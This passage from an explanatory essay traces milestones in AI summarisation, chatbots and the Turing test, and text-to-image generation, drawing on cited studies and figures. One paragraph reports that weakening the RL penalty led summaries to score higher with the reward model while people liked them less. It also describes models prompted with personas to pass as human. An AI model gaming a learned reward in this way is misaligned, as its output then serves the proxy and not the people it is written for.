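Two summaries with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a summary that leads by 2 points has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the choices in the data as probable as possible.

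In the last stage the summariser wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring output more likely. The full reward was

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π^SFT is the probability that the original, imitation-trained model assigns to the summary, and π^RL is the probability that the new model assigns to it. The second term lowers the new model's score when it drifts towards text that the original would hardly ever have written. This matters because the reward model only approximates human taste. As the team weakened the penalty, the summaries first improved and then got worse, until people liked summaries less the higher the reward model scored them.

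Labellers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion weights to the posters' own 61% of the time. A model ten times its size that had only learned to imitate human-written summaries was preferred to the posters 43% of the time. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion weights was preferred about 65% of the time after the researchers corrected for its longer summaries.

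These results show a real advantage for the training method, but the human summaries it was compared with were weak. People summarising their own Reddit posts have no particular reason to be careful, and labellers gave full marks to only 23% of their summaries, compared with 45% of the larger model's. On news articles, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, to the CNN/DailyMail reference summaries. A program could therefore match those references and still be worse than lead-3.

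ROUGE had become nearly useless by this point. Its scores matched labellers' preferences about 57% of the time when the summaries came from the imitation-trained models. For the preference-trained model's summaries, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance.

### The parity claims of 2022 and 2023

The next human comparisons used versions of GPT-3, a large language model, that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. A user could paste in an article and ask for a summary without the model needing any training on article-summary pairs.

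*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from spring and early summer 2022, too recent to be in the older test data. Three readers per article compared summaries from GPT-3 and two systems trained on standard summarisation datasets, then picked the best and the worst (they could choose more than one). By majority vote, GPT-3 was best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC ones, while the runners-up got 36% and 30% respectively. On the standard test sets, GPT-3's ROUGE scores were well below those of the same rivals and even below published scores for lead-3.

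The study didn't include any human writers, though its result is sometimes taken as evidence of human parity. It showed that readers disagree a lot, as all three agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles.

Zhang and colleagues made the missing comparison between freelance writers and a language model. They hired six writers with experience of blog posts, product descriptions and similar work, and paid them $4 per article to summarise news in around 50 words, as if for a newsletter. They asked an instruction-trained GPT-3 for 25-word summaries, because it always exceeded the requested length. The summaries averaged 53 words for the writers and 52 for the model.

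Six annotators then compared 100 pairs of summaries without knowing who had written which. The writers had paraphrased much more than the model, and their copied passages averaged two words, compared with the model's 12. Yet the annotators preferred the writers and the model equally often overall, and judged the human summary more informative only 51.1% of the time.

This is the best early evidence for parity on news, but the even split may mean either that the summaries are equally good or that the annotators' tastes differ so much that their votes cancel out. Agreement between annotators on overall preference was only 0.07, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, while each annotator's own leaning was fairly stable, so differences in taste explain a good deal of the split. Still, a large and obvious human advantage would probably have shown up anyway. The comparison supports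 parity with competent freelancers on short news articles, but it is little evidence of parity with an expert condensing a difficult document.

Zhang's team also found that instruction training mattered more than size. With no examples in the prompt, an instruction-trained model with 350 million weights produced more coherent and relevant summaries of CNN articles than a version with 175 billion weights and no such training. The larger model often failed to follow the request. Part of the apparent jump in 2022 therefore came from training models to follow instructions.

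### Faults in harder summaries

Summarising science is a good test because a small change of wording can turn a true finding into an unsupported claim. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. It looked for three kinds of broadening: dropping a quantity ("70% of patients improved" becomes "patients improve"), changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

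Peters and Chin-Yee found that 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained such a broad conclusion. So did 65–80% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts and 76–93% of those by Meta's LLaMA 3.3, depending on the instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share was much closer to that of the originals, at 24–39%. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies could raise the share, as it did for DeepSeek, from 46% with a plain request to 87%.

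The models also did worse than experts who had summarised the same clinical articles for a medical journal's digest. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models. The paper's abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. If 40% of expert summaries drew a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply 76% for the models, slightly under twice as many.

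Some of these changes are harmless. "The drug reduces pain" may be justified even if the article used "reduced". The researchers didn't judge whether the broader claims were true, but someone who asks for a summary of a trial needs to know what the trial found. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates are probably outdated.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on material much harder to summarise than a short news story. It included very long Chinese literary texts, EU legal documents in 24 languages, videos of academic talks, groups of news articles on one event, and research papers to rewrite for a general audience. For each item, three readers ranked a human summary and the five machine summaries without knowing which was which.

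The human summary ranked above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. Readers found the human summaries more informative and more faithful, by 0.17 to 0.51 points on a five-point scale, but they found the summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude more coherent. These figures pool different kinds of material, so they don't show how large the gap is on very long documents. When the researchers commissioned new human summaries that no model could have seen in training, the human lead in content grew.

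Liu and colleagues argue that earlier studies overrated machine summaries by asking readers for a single overall preference, since readers can miss omissions when the prose is fluent. This can't fully explain the difference in results, because their own readers also ranked the human summaries higher overall. Harder material and better human writers probably account for much of it.

A stronger objection concerns how unsupported statements are counted. A checker that compares a summary only with its source counts every outside fact as an error, even a correct explanation that a science writer added on purpose. On the research papers, the human summaries scored below the models' average under this rule, but their scores recovered once the checkers could consult outside sources. The rule may partly explain earlier findings that machines invent less than people.

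### From first demonstration to parity

Luhn's 1958 program was the first demonstration of extraction. The first demonstration of abstraction could be either FRUMP or Rush's 2015 headline writer. FRUMP, which Gerald DeJong described in 1982, pulled facts out of news stories and put them into prepared sentences, but people had written its templates by hand for one kind of material. Rush's program learned from examples what to write.

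Routine use of automatic summaries has no clear starting year. Liu and colleagues count the snippets under search results as summaries, and people have relied on those since the 1990s. Peters and Chin-Yee write that by 2025 researchers, reporters and students were increasingly using chatbots to summarise whole documents.

Models reached human parity in 2020 when compared with Reddit users' summaries of their own posts, and in 2023 when compared with freelancers' summaries of short news articles. They hadn't reached it on Liu's mixture of harder documents by June 2026. Counting from Luhn in 1958, the three waits are 62, 65 and more than 68 years. Counting from Rush in 2015, they are five, eight and more than 11 years.

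## Chatbots

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test for conversation in 1950, before any program could attempt it. In this "imitation game", now called the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, who both try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell which is which.

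Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage of 10^9 binary digits (about 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Home computers had that much storage by 2000, but no program could play that well. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, note that some writers have treated fooling interrogators 30% of the time as a pass mark, though Turing may not have meant it as one. They prefer 50%, the score a machine would get if interrogators could only guess.

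In a BBC radio discussion in 1952, Turing said it would take at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance at the game with no questions barred. This was half a century later than his earlier forecast, presumably because he had a harder version of the game in mind.

### The first Loebner contest

The businessman Hugh Loebner funded an annual prize for the most human-like program, and the first contest took place in Boston in November 1991. The organisers recruited ten judges through a newspaper advertisement. The judges chatted with programs and hidden people and ranked them from least to most human. Each program had to discuss only one topic, which its author chose. The judges had to talk naturally, without "trickery or guile".

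The winner was Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, whose topic was "whimsical conversation". Five of the ten judges thought it was a person. Three judges also thought a woman answering questions about Shakespeare was a machine, because she knew too much.

Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, criticised the contest in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). Turing's test is hard because the interrogator may ask about anything, and the organisers had removed that freedom. Weintraub's choice of topic was especially clever, since a nonsensical reply can pass for whimsy. Shieber thought no program was close to passing the full test, so a yearly prize would go to whoever was best at exploiting the judges. He compared it to a prize for human flight, offered centuries before aircraft, that would go to the best jumper.

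The later contests mostly support his view. Organisers dropped the topic limits in 1995, but the prize kept going to programs that followed hand-written rules or reused stored replies. The contest ended in 2020, and according to Jones and Bergen, no program had passed by then.

### Rules, stored replies and personas

The best-known early chatbot is ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s. It looks for a keyword and turns the user's statement into a question, so that "I am unhappy" produces "How long have you been unhappy?" Some users believed it understood them, a tendency researchers call the ELIZA effect.

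Richard Wallace began A.L.I.C.E. in 1995 and won the Loebner contest with it three times. It works much like ELIZA but has some 40,000 rules, compared with about 200. Each rule pairs a pattern with a reply, for example:

`MY NAME IS *` → `Nice to meet you, *.`

An asterisk in a pattern stands for any words. If a user types "My name is Anna", the program finds the matching pattern and copies "Anna" into the reply. It does the same with "My name is none of your business", and greets the user as "None Of Your Business". Some rules only rephrase the input, turning "Do you know who Socrates is?" into "Who is Socrates?", so Wallace needed to write only one answer for both. When no other pattern matches, a catch-all rule changes the subject.

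Wallace improved the program by reading its logs and writing replies to the most common inputs it had missed. This works well for the first minute or so, because people open conversations in similar ways, but it works badly later, when the right reply depends on what both sides have already said and no one can write a rule for every possible history.

Rollo Carpenter's chatbot Jabberwacky, online from 1997, reused what visitors typed instead of following hand-written rules. If a visitor had once answered "Do you like cats?", the program could give that answer to the next person who asked. Its successor, Cleverbot, worked the same way with a much larger store of replies. At a festival in Guwahati, India, in 2011, audience members watched four-minute chats and voted on who was human. They voted Cleverbot human 59% of the time and the real people human 63% of the time.

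Every line Cleverbot used had come from a person, so single replies sounded human. But the lines came from thousands of people, so the program could sound like a married man in one reply and a schoolgirl a few replies later. Four minutes is often too short for this inconsistency to show, and the voters in Guwahati were mostly spectators who couldn't ask a follow-up question.

Eugene Goostman, a chatbot built by Vladimir Veselov and colleagues, pretended to be a 13-year-old writing in a second language (Kastrenakes, *Ray Kurzweil and other experts say chatbot didn’t pass Turing Test*). Judges could therefore attribute odd grammar to the language, and ignorance or sudden changes of subject to age. At a contest in London in June 2014, 33% of the judges took it for human after five-minute conversations, and the organisers announced that a computer had passed the Turing test for the first time.

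Goostman's 33% in 2014 is above Turing's 30%, but it is weak evidence. There were 30 judges, so the margin of error runs from roughly 17% to 53%. ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, scored 22–23% in later experiments under similar time limits, which is inside that range. The 2014 result therefore doesn't show whether Goostman was any better at conversation than ELIZA.

### Programs that learned to converse

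In 2015 Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained an encoder-decoder network on film subtitles, treating each line as an input and the next line as the output. They put the same 200 questions to their network and to Cleverbot. At least three of four judges preferred the network's answer on 97 questions and Cleverbot's on 60. The network composed its own sentences, but it was no more consistent than Cleverbot. When asked about its job twice in slightly different words, it answered first that it was a lawyer and then that it was a doctor.

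Google's Meena, announced in January 2020, had 2.6 billion weights and was trained on about 40 billion words of public social-media conversations. Google's researchers asked raters whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. "I don't know" makes sense in reply to almost anything, but it isn't specific. The percentage of replies that made sense and the percentage that were specific averaged 79% for Meena, 86% for people and 56% for Cleverbot.

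The researchers also found that this score closely followed perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts text. For *N* words or word-pieces to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Versions of Meena with lower perplexity held better conversations. This finding was important because developers already knew how to lower perplexity with more data and larger networks, so they could expect better chatbots without writing rules about conversation.

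OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It was a GPT language model that OpenAI had trained further on written dialogues and human preferences, as it had done earlier for summaries. ChatGPT had a million users within five days and 100 million weekly users a year later, and it passed a billion weekly users in 2026.

People used ChatGPT to draft letters, explain homework and write code, which A.L.I.C.E. and Cleverbot couldn't do. Few wanted a program that could pass for a person. ChatGPT identifies itself as an AI when asked, so in its ordinary form it would fail Turing's test as soon as a judge asked whether it was human.

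### The Jones and Bergen experiments

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists then at the University of California San Diego, ran the first well-controlled Turing tests of large language models. For the 2024 experiment they recruited 500 people online. Some served as human witnesses, and the rest were interrogators, who each chatted for up to five minutes with GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a person and then decided whether that witness was human. This is a "two-party" test because each interrogator talks to a single witness.

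In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of games, which is statistically no different from guessing. They judged ELIZA human in only 22%, so they were paying some attention. They judged real people human in 67%, significantly more often than GPT-4. If half of the witnesses had been people and half GPT-4, interrogators with these rates would have been right about 57% of the time, only slightly better than guessing. The final version of the paper added a test on students in which the newer GPT-4o was judged human 77% of the time and people 71%.

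*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) returned to Turing's original design. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side and had to choose which was the human, so interrogators could no longer call everyone human. The participants were 126 students and 158 online workers, who took turns as interrogators and witnesses. The 1,023 games analysed had a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes. The researchers then ran another 396 games with new participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

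| Witness | Two-party, 5 minutes: judged human | Three-party, 5 minutes: chosen over the person | Three-party, 15 minutes: chosen over the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4 with persona | 54% | | |
| GPT-3.5 with persona | 50% | | |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | | 36% | |
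| ELIZA | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | | 21% | |
| People | 67% | | |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human 73% of the time. LLaMa-3.1, a model from Meta, passed less clearly. Online workers chose it 65% of the time and students 45%. The student figure comes from 108 games, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 36%, and students may have been somewhat better than chance at telling it from a person.

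### The persona prompt

Every language model in the three-party test was told to convince the interrogator that it was human, and was given the rules of the game and some recent news. The "persona" versions were also told to act like a young, introverted person who was familiar with internet culture and fond of slang. In the 2024 experiment, the prompt had also included instructions to make spelling mistakes and show limited knowledge of languages and mathematics. GPT-4.5's success rate fell by half without the persona.

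The persona of a shy teenager who types short messages suited the way interrogators questioned the witnesses, and it gave the interrogators little to check. They made small talk in 61% of the three-party games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. In explaining their verdicts, they most often cited style, such as a typo or a casual phrase. Ignorance was also one of the more reliable signs of a human witness, so a machine had to avoid displaying much of its knowledge.

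Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, considers this a trick of the same kind as Goostman's. In *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, he writes that ChatGPT without a persona did worse than ELIZA. That is true of GPT-4o, but the difference was under two percentage points and could easily be chance. GPT-4.5 without a persona scored 13 points higher than ELIZA, although this wasn't statistically significant within either group of participants.

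Jones and Bergen reply that all programs need instructions, and that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a prompt. They also argue that a trick can stop a machine from looking artificial but can't by itself make it look more human than the real person it is compared with. I find this only partly convincing as an interpretation of the 73% result. Nobody coached the human witnesses, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

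In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen makes the narrower criticism that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves how to do so. A newer model seems to have worked this out. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 the instructions that human players received and asked it to write its own role prompt. They then used that prompt in a three-party test in Finnish, adding only a requirement that its answers be about as long as the human's.

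The Finnish judges did no better than chance. At the end of their games, 17 chose correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. The researchers had expected the model to fail, partly because it had seen much less Finnish than English and partly because everyday Finnish differs a lot from the written language. But judges who relied on language were wrong more often than right, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person. With only 36 judges, the test can't rule out a moderate ability to spot the machine.

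### Longer and harder tests

Five minutes was Turing's own figure, but such a short test limits how much an interrogator can find out. Among online workers in the original three-party games, LLaMa-3.1's success rate was 65% in the five-minute test and 56% in the 15-minute test. The difference could be chance, and both figures are above half. In 15-minute games with a median of 22 messages per conversation, GPT-5 did at least as well as the people it faced. So the five-minute result doesn't seem to depend on the short limit, at least when ordinary people ask the questions.

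The Finnish games lasted longer, at 30 to 100 minutes, but the judges asked a median of five questions each and had to answer another player's questions at the same time. It would be misleading to cite the games as hour-long interrogations.

Other formats have been harder for machines. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people and several language models chatted in groups, and the people distinguished humans from models with 72% accuracy. The models' messages were over three times as long as the humans', which is the clue that the Finnish researchers had removed. In the speech tests of *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged each system to be human at most 38% of the time in both English and Chinese. They recognised real speakers as human 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese.

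Software can also find differences that people miss. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programs could pick out the human witness in 557 pairs of conversations from the three-party test. The human interrogators had been right in 55% of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 78%, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, in 89%. These programs are newer than the models they judged and may have learned from those models' output, so they might do worse against current models. Still, the conversations contained plenty of evidence about which witness was human, so the three-party test showed only that its participants had trouble telling the models from people.

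A bet made in 2002 sets a much stricter standard. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) puts the stake at $20,000 and says that Kurzweil refused to count Goostman as a pass, even though counting it would have helped him win.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. Three judges each interview one computer and three people for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to meet two conditions:

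- At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
- When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, the computer's median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three people.

Two hours is eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longest games. A machine would have to keep its life story consistent and handle questions designed to expose it. A committee that includes both bettors or their representatives picks the judges, but with only three judges, luck matters. If each judge independently took a candidate for human 67% of the time, as interrogators did with real people in the 2024 experiment, a real person would fail the first condition about one time in four. A machine taken for human 54% of the time, as GPT-4 was, would meet it 56% of the time.

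Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and in October 2025 they gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. That seems reasonable given the 15-minute results, but those results are not a substitute for the longer test.

### Whether a pass says anything about AGI

Machines have passed Turing's test by the figure in his 1950 forecast. Interrogators who could ask whatever they liked identified GPT-4.5 correctly in 27% of games, far below his 70%. Jones and Bergen first circulated this result in March 2025, about 25 years later than he forecast. If the result also meets the condition he discussed in 1952, his "at least 100 years" was at least 27 years too long. Someone who thinks Turing had expert interrogators or a long examination in mind can fairly say the question is still open.

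The connection to AGI is weaker, because passing is neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI as defined here. Turing hoped that an interrogator could examine a machine on almost any human activity, so a machine that passed would have shown very broad ability. But most interrogators in these experiments asked about hobbies and daily life, so GPT-4.5 could win without showing that it could do an accountant's or an engineer's work. A machine that could do both jobs might lose because it knew too much or answered too well.

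There are still good reasons to count passing the test as some evidence of general ability. A model can't prepare by memorising a fixed set of answers, and the interrogator can press on any weakness that turns up. Segersven and Henttonen add that talking like a member of a community takes much unstated knowledge, so it is more than mimicry. A pass under the rules of Kurzweil's bet would be better evidence, because two hours leave time for hard questions.

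Some researchers would rather stop comparing AI with people. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* arguing that the Turing test's focus on human-like intelligence still shapes discussion of AGI, years after researchers stopped using the test as a formal benchmark. ChatGPT supports part of their case, since it became useful to a billion people while being presented as a machine.

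### The dates for conversation

ELIZA was the first demonstration of open-ended typed conversation, in 1966, though it did not understand what was said. The first demonstration of a neural network that learned to converse from a large body of dialogue came around 2015. People had long chatted with Cleverbot for fun, but routine use of a chatbot for general help began with ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

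Chatbots reached human parity in 2025, in a five-minute typed test with lay interrogators and a persona prompt. The speech systems tested by early 2026 were still well short of parity. Chatbots came into routine use in 2022, 56 years after ELIZA and seven years after the neural networks of 2015. Parity came 59 years after ELIZA and ten years after those networks.

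## Making images from text

A program that turns a description into a picture has to make the picture convincing and match the words. Oddly, programs could follow some descriptions before they could produce convincing pictures. A system from 2001 could put a bird on top of a cat, but only by using ready-made figures of both. By 2022 programs could paint almost anything in almost any style, but when asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut.

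### WordsEye

In 2001, Coyne and Sproat's *WordsEye* described a program from AT&T Labs that built 3D scenes from ordinary English. WordsEye parsed each sentence, listed the objects, actions and relations in it, and applied hand-written "depiction rules" to choose 3D models and place them. For "The bird is on the cat", it moved the bird until its base met the cat's top surface, both of which someone had marked on the models. The rule for "kick" put an object larger than about three feet on the ground in front of the kicker, and a smaller one in the air just above the foot.

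The program had about 2,000 models and entries for about 1,300 nouns and 2,300 verbs. If it had no model for a word, it put the word itself into the scene in solid 3D letters. Users could add models, but somebody had to build each one and mark its parts and surfaces, and each new model helped only with the words it illustrated. Expert systems had run into much the same problem. The program also had trouble varying the models it had. Coyne and Sproat listed "John has a long red nose" as something it couldn't yet draw, because it had no way to reshape one part of a model.

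### The first learned pictures

*Generating Images from Captions with Attention* (Mansimov, Parisotto and colleagues, 2015) describes alignDRAW, a network that needed no library. It learned from 82,783 photographs, each with at least five captions. It started with a blank canvas and added a patch at each step, using attention to weight the words of the caption. Every bus that the training captions called a school bus was yellow, but alignDRAW could produce a recognisable blue one. It also produced a stop sign flying through a blue sky.

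The pictures were only 32 × 32 pixels, and so blurry that Mansimov and colleagues sharpened them with a second network. They admitted that the cats and dogs were hard to tell apart.

Blur is a natural result of training a network to get each pixel right on average. If a dog's ear could be in either of two places, a faint ear in both gives a smaller error than a sharp ear in the wrong one. Adversarial networks, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, avoid this by training two networks against each other:

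1. The generator *G* turns a list of random numbers *z* into a picture.
2. The discriminator *D* receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and gives each one a probability of being real.
3. Backpropagation adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise that probability for real pictures and lower it for generated ones.
4. Backpropagation then runs through the discriminator into the generator, and adjusts the generator's weights so that its pictures get a higher probability.

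The two networks repeat these steps many thousands of times. In symbols, they pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

A faint double ear now costs the generator a lot, because no real photograph has one and the discriminator soon learns to detect it.

Scott Reed and colleagues applied this to captions in 2016. They gave both networks the caption and also showed the discriminator real photographs with the wrong captions, which it had to reject, so the generator could no longer succeed by drawing a convincing bird of the wrong colour. Their pictures were 64 × 64 pixels. StackGAN reached 256 × 256 by drawing a rough 64-pixel version and refining it with a second generator. AttnGAN, in 2017, used the words most relevant to each region of the picture when drawing that region. These systems did well on birds and flowers,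 but on everyday scenes with several objects they tended to produce plausible colours and textures around shapes that were incoherent when viewed closely.

Adversarial training is also unstable. If the discriminator becomes too much better than the generator, the generator no longer gets a useful training signal. A generator may also produce only a few kinds of picture that reliably fool the discriminator.

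In January 2021, OpenAI's DALL-E went back to predicting the next item in a sequence. One network compressed a 256 × 256 picture into 1,024 codes, the same as the number of pixels in an alignDRAW image. A transformer with 12 billion weights then learned to continue a caption with the codes of a matching picture, much as a language model continues a sentence. DALL-E could draw an armchair in the shape of an avocado, but when a caption named several objects, it often mixed up their colours.

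### CLIP and diffusion

OpenAI announced a second model, CLIP, alongside DALL-E. CLIP doesn't draw anything. It measures how well a picture and a text match, by turning each into a list of numbers and comparing the two lists. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pictures with their captions, in large batches. Within a batch of *N* pairs, *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between picture *i* and caption *j*, and the model's probability that caption *j* belongs to picture *i* is

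$$P(j\mid i)=\frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

where τ controls how sharply the model favours the best match. Training raises the probability of the true caption, and does the same in the other direction, from captions to pictures. OpenAI used CLIP to rank DALL-E's attempts and keep the best.

Diffusion models supplied better pictures. Training starts with a real picture *x*₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

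$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number *a*ₜ falls from almost 1, when the picture is nearly clean, to almost 0, when only noise is left. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and learns to predict the noise. Because the developers added the noise, they always know the correct prediction, which makes training far steadier than training two networks against each other.

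To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes a little of what it predicted and repeats. At first the noise contains no picture, so the prediction depends almost entirely on the caption. If the caption is "red basketball", the early steps might produce only a vague reddish patch. That patch makes a ball there more likely at the next step, and after some dozens of steps the program is adding the seams.

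The caption's influence can still be weak, so the program usually predicts the noise twice, with the caption and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{without}}+w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{with}}-\varepsilon_{\text{without}}),\qquad w>1$$

DALL-E 2, which OpenAI announced in April 2022, converted the caption into a list of numbers like the one CLIP would give a matching picture. A diffusion model then used that list to draw a picture of up to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. Stable Diffusion, which followed in August, used the text half of CLIP to represent the caption. It worked on a compressed version of the picture, so it could run on a good home computer at 512 × 512 pixels. Google's Imagen, announced in May, instead used a language model trained only on text to represent the caption.

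Imagen's choice of text encoder mattered because CLIP can do well in training without learning much about word order. CLIP has to pick the right caption for a photograph out of thousands of unrelated ones. Recognizing a fox, an astronaut and some lipstick is usually enough, because the batch will hardly ever contain another caption that puts the lipstick on the other character.

### Scott Alexander's bet

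Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, noticed this weakness in DALL-E 2. He guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of it, within months. A reader called Vitor replied that a true solution might be as hard as AGI itself. In June 2022 they bet $100 on five scenes:

- in stained glass, a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
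- in oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- as pixel art, a farmer inside a cathedral, holding a red basketball

On 1 June 2025 the best available model would get ten attempts at each scene. Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail.

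Three months later, in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed that Google's Imagen had managed the scenes with the cat, the llama and the basketball. Imagen would not generate people, so he had asked for robots instead. By his count, Parti, another Google model, got two scenes right, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion got none.

After readers objected, Surge AI, a company that hires people to evaluate AI output, showed the pictures to ten of its raters. Only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether a globe near the llama's rear was a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot looked like a farmer. When 20 raters compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 without knowing which was which, they preferred Imagen on three prompts and DALL-E 2 on two. Imagen was therefore not clearly the breakthrough Alexander had thought it was, and he withdrew the claim.

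| Date | Model | Scenes right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by the agreed judge |

The table follows Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, which announced the final result in 2025. GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try. The agreed judge, a writer known as Gwern, accepted the basketball as red after allowing for the picture's yellow tint. Until then, grading had been a matter of opinion. For Imagen 3, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* counts four successes, while Alexander counted three.

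Forecasters had expected Alexander to win sooner. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community estimate of 90%, from 85 forecasters, that Surge AI's founder would declare him the winner that year, which didn't happen. Alexander was right about the three years, but his original guess of a few months was far too short. OpenAI built image generation into GPT-4o's language model itself, so GPT-4o wasn't just a bigger DALL-E 2. The result supports Alexander's idea that better handling of language was the missing piece, but it doesn't show that more data and computing power would have been enough without a change of design.

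Gary Marcus agrees that Alexander won, but disputes that image models have mastered "compositionality", the ability to build a whole correctly from its parts. *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* points out that the five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five figures on a stage, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed all four times. Alexander had also found that a prompt combining the fox, the basketball, the raven and a newspaper headline failed.

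Training on the published prompts probably can't explain the whole improvement. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, a prompt that wasn't one of the published five. But his main objection is sound, since five short scenes are a tiny sample of what people might ask for. He also predicted that simple counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

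One of his older examples no longer holds. In 2022 he used a horse riding an astronaut to show that image models fell back on the more usual arrangement. In April 2026 Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut who rides a pelican on a bicycle. Without being asked, the model also added a legible road sign that read "WHY ARE YOU LIKE THIS".

### Telling generated pictures from photographs

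Researchers have also tested whether people can tell generated pictures from photographs. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, for which the researchers generated over 3,000 pictures of people and kept 450 that didn't look artificial at first glance. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online game from Microsoft that mixed easy and difficult pictures. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) used only difficult ones, and *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) used portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3.

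| Study | Participants | Generated pictures | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues | 50,444 | Three generators, 2024 | 76% on generated, 74% on real |
| Roca and colleagues | About 12,500 | Mixed generators, to August 2024 | 62% |
| Pavão | 165 | Difficult Midjourney pictures | 54% |
| Kim and Kim | 1,664 | Portraits, models of July 2025 | 85% |

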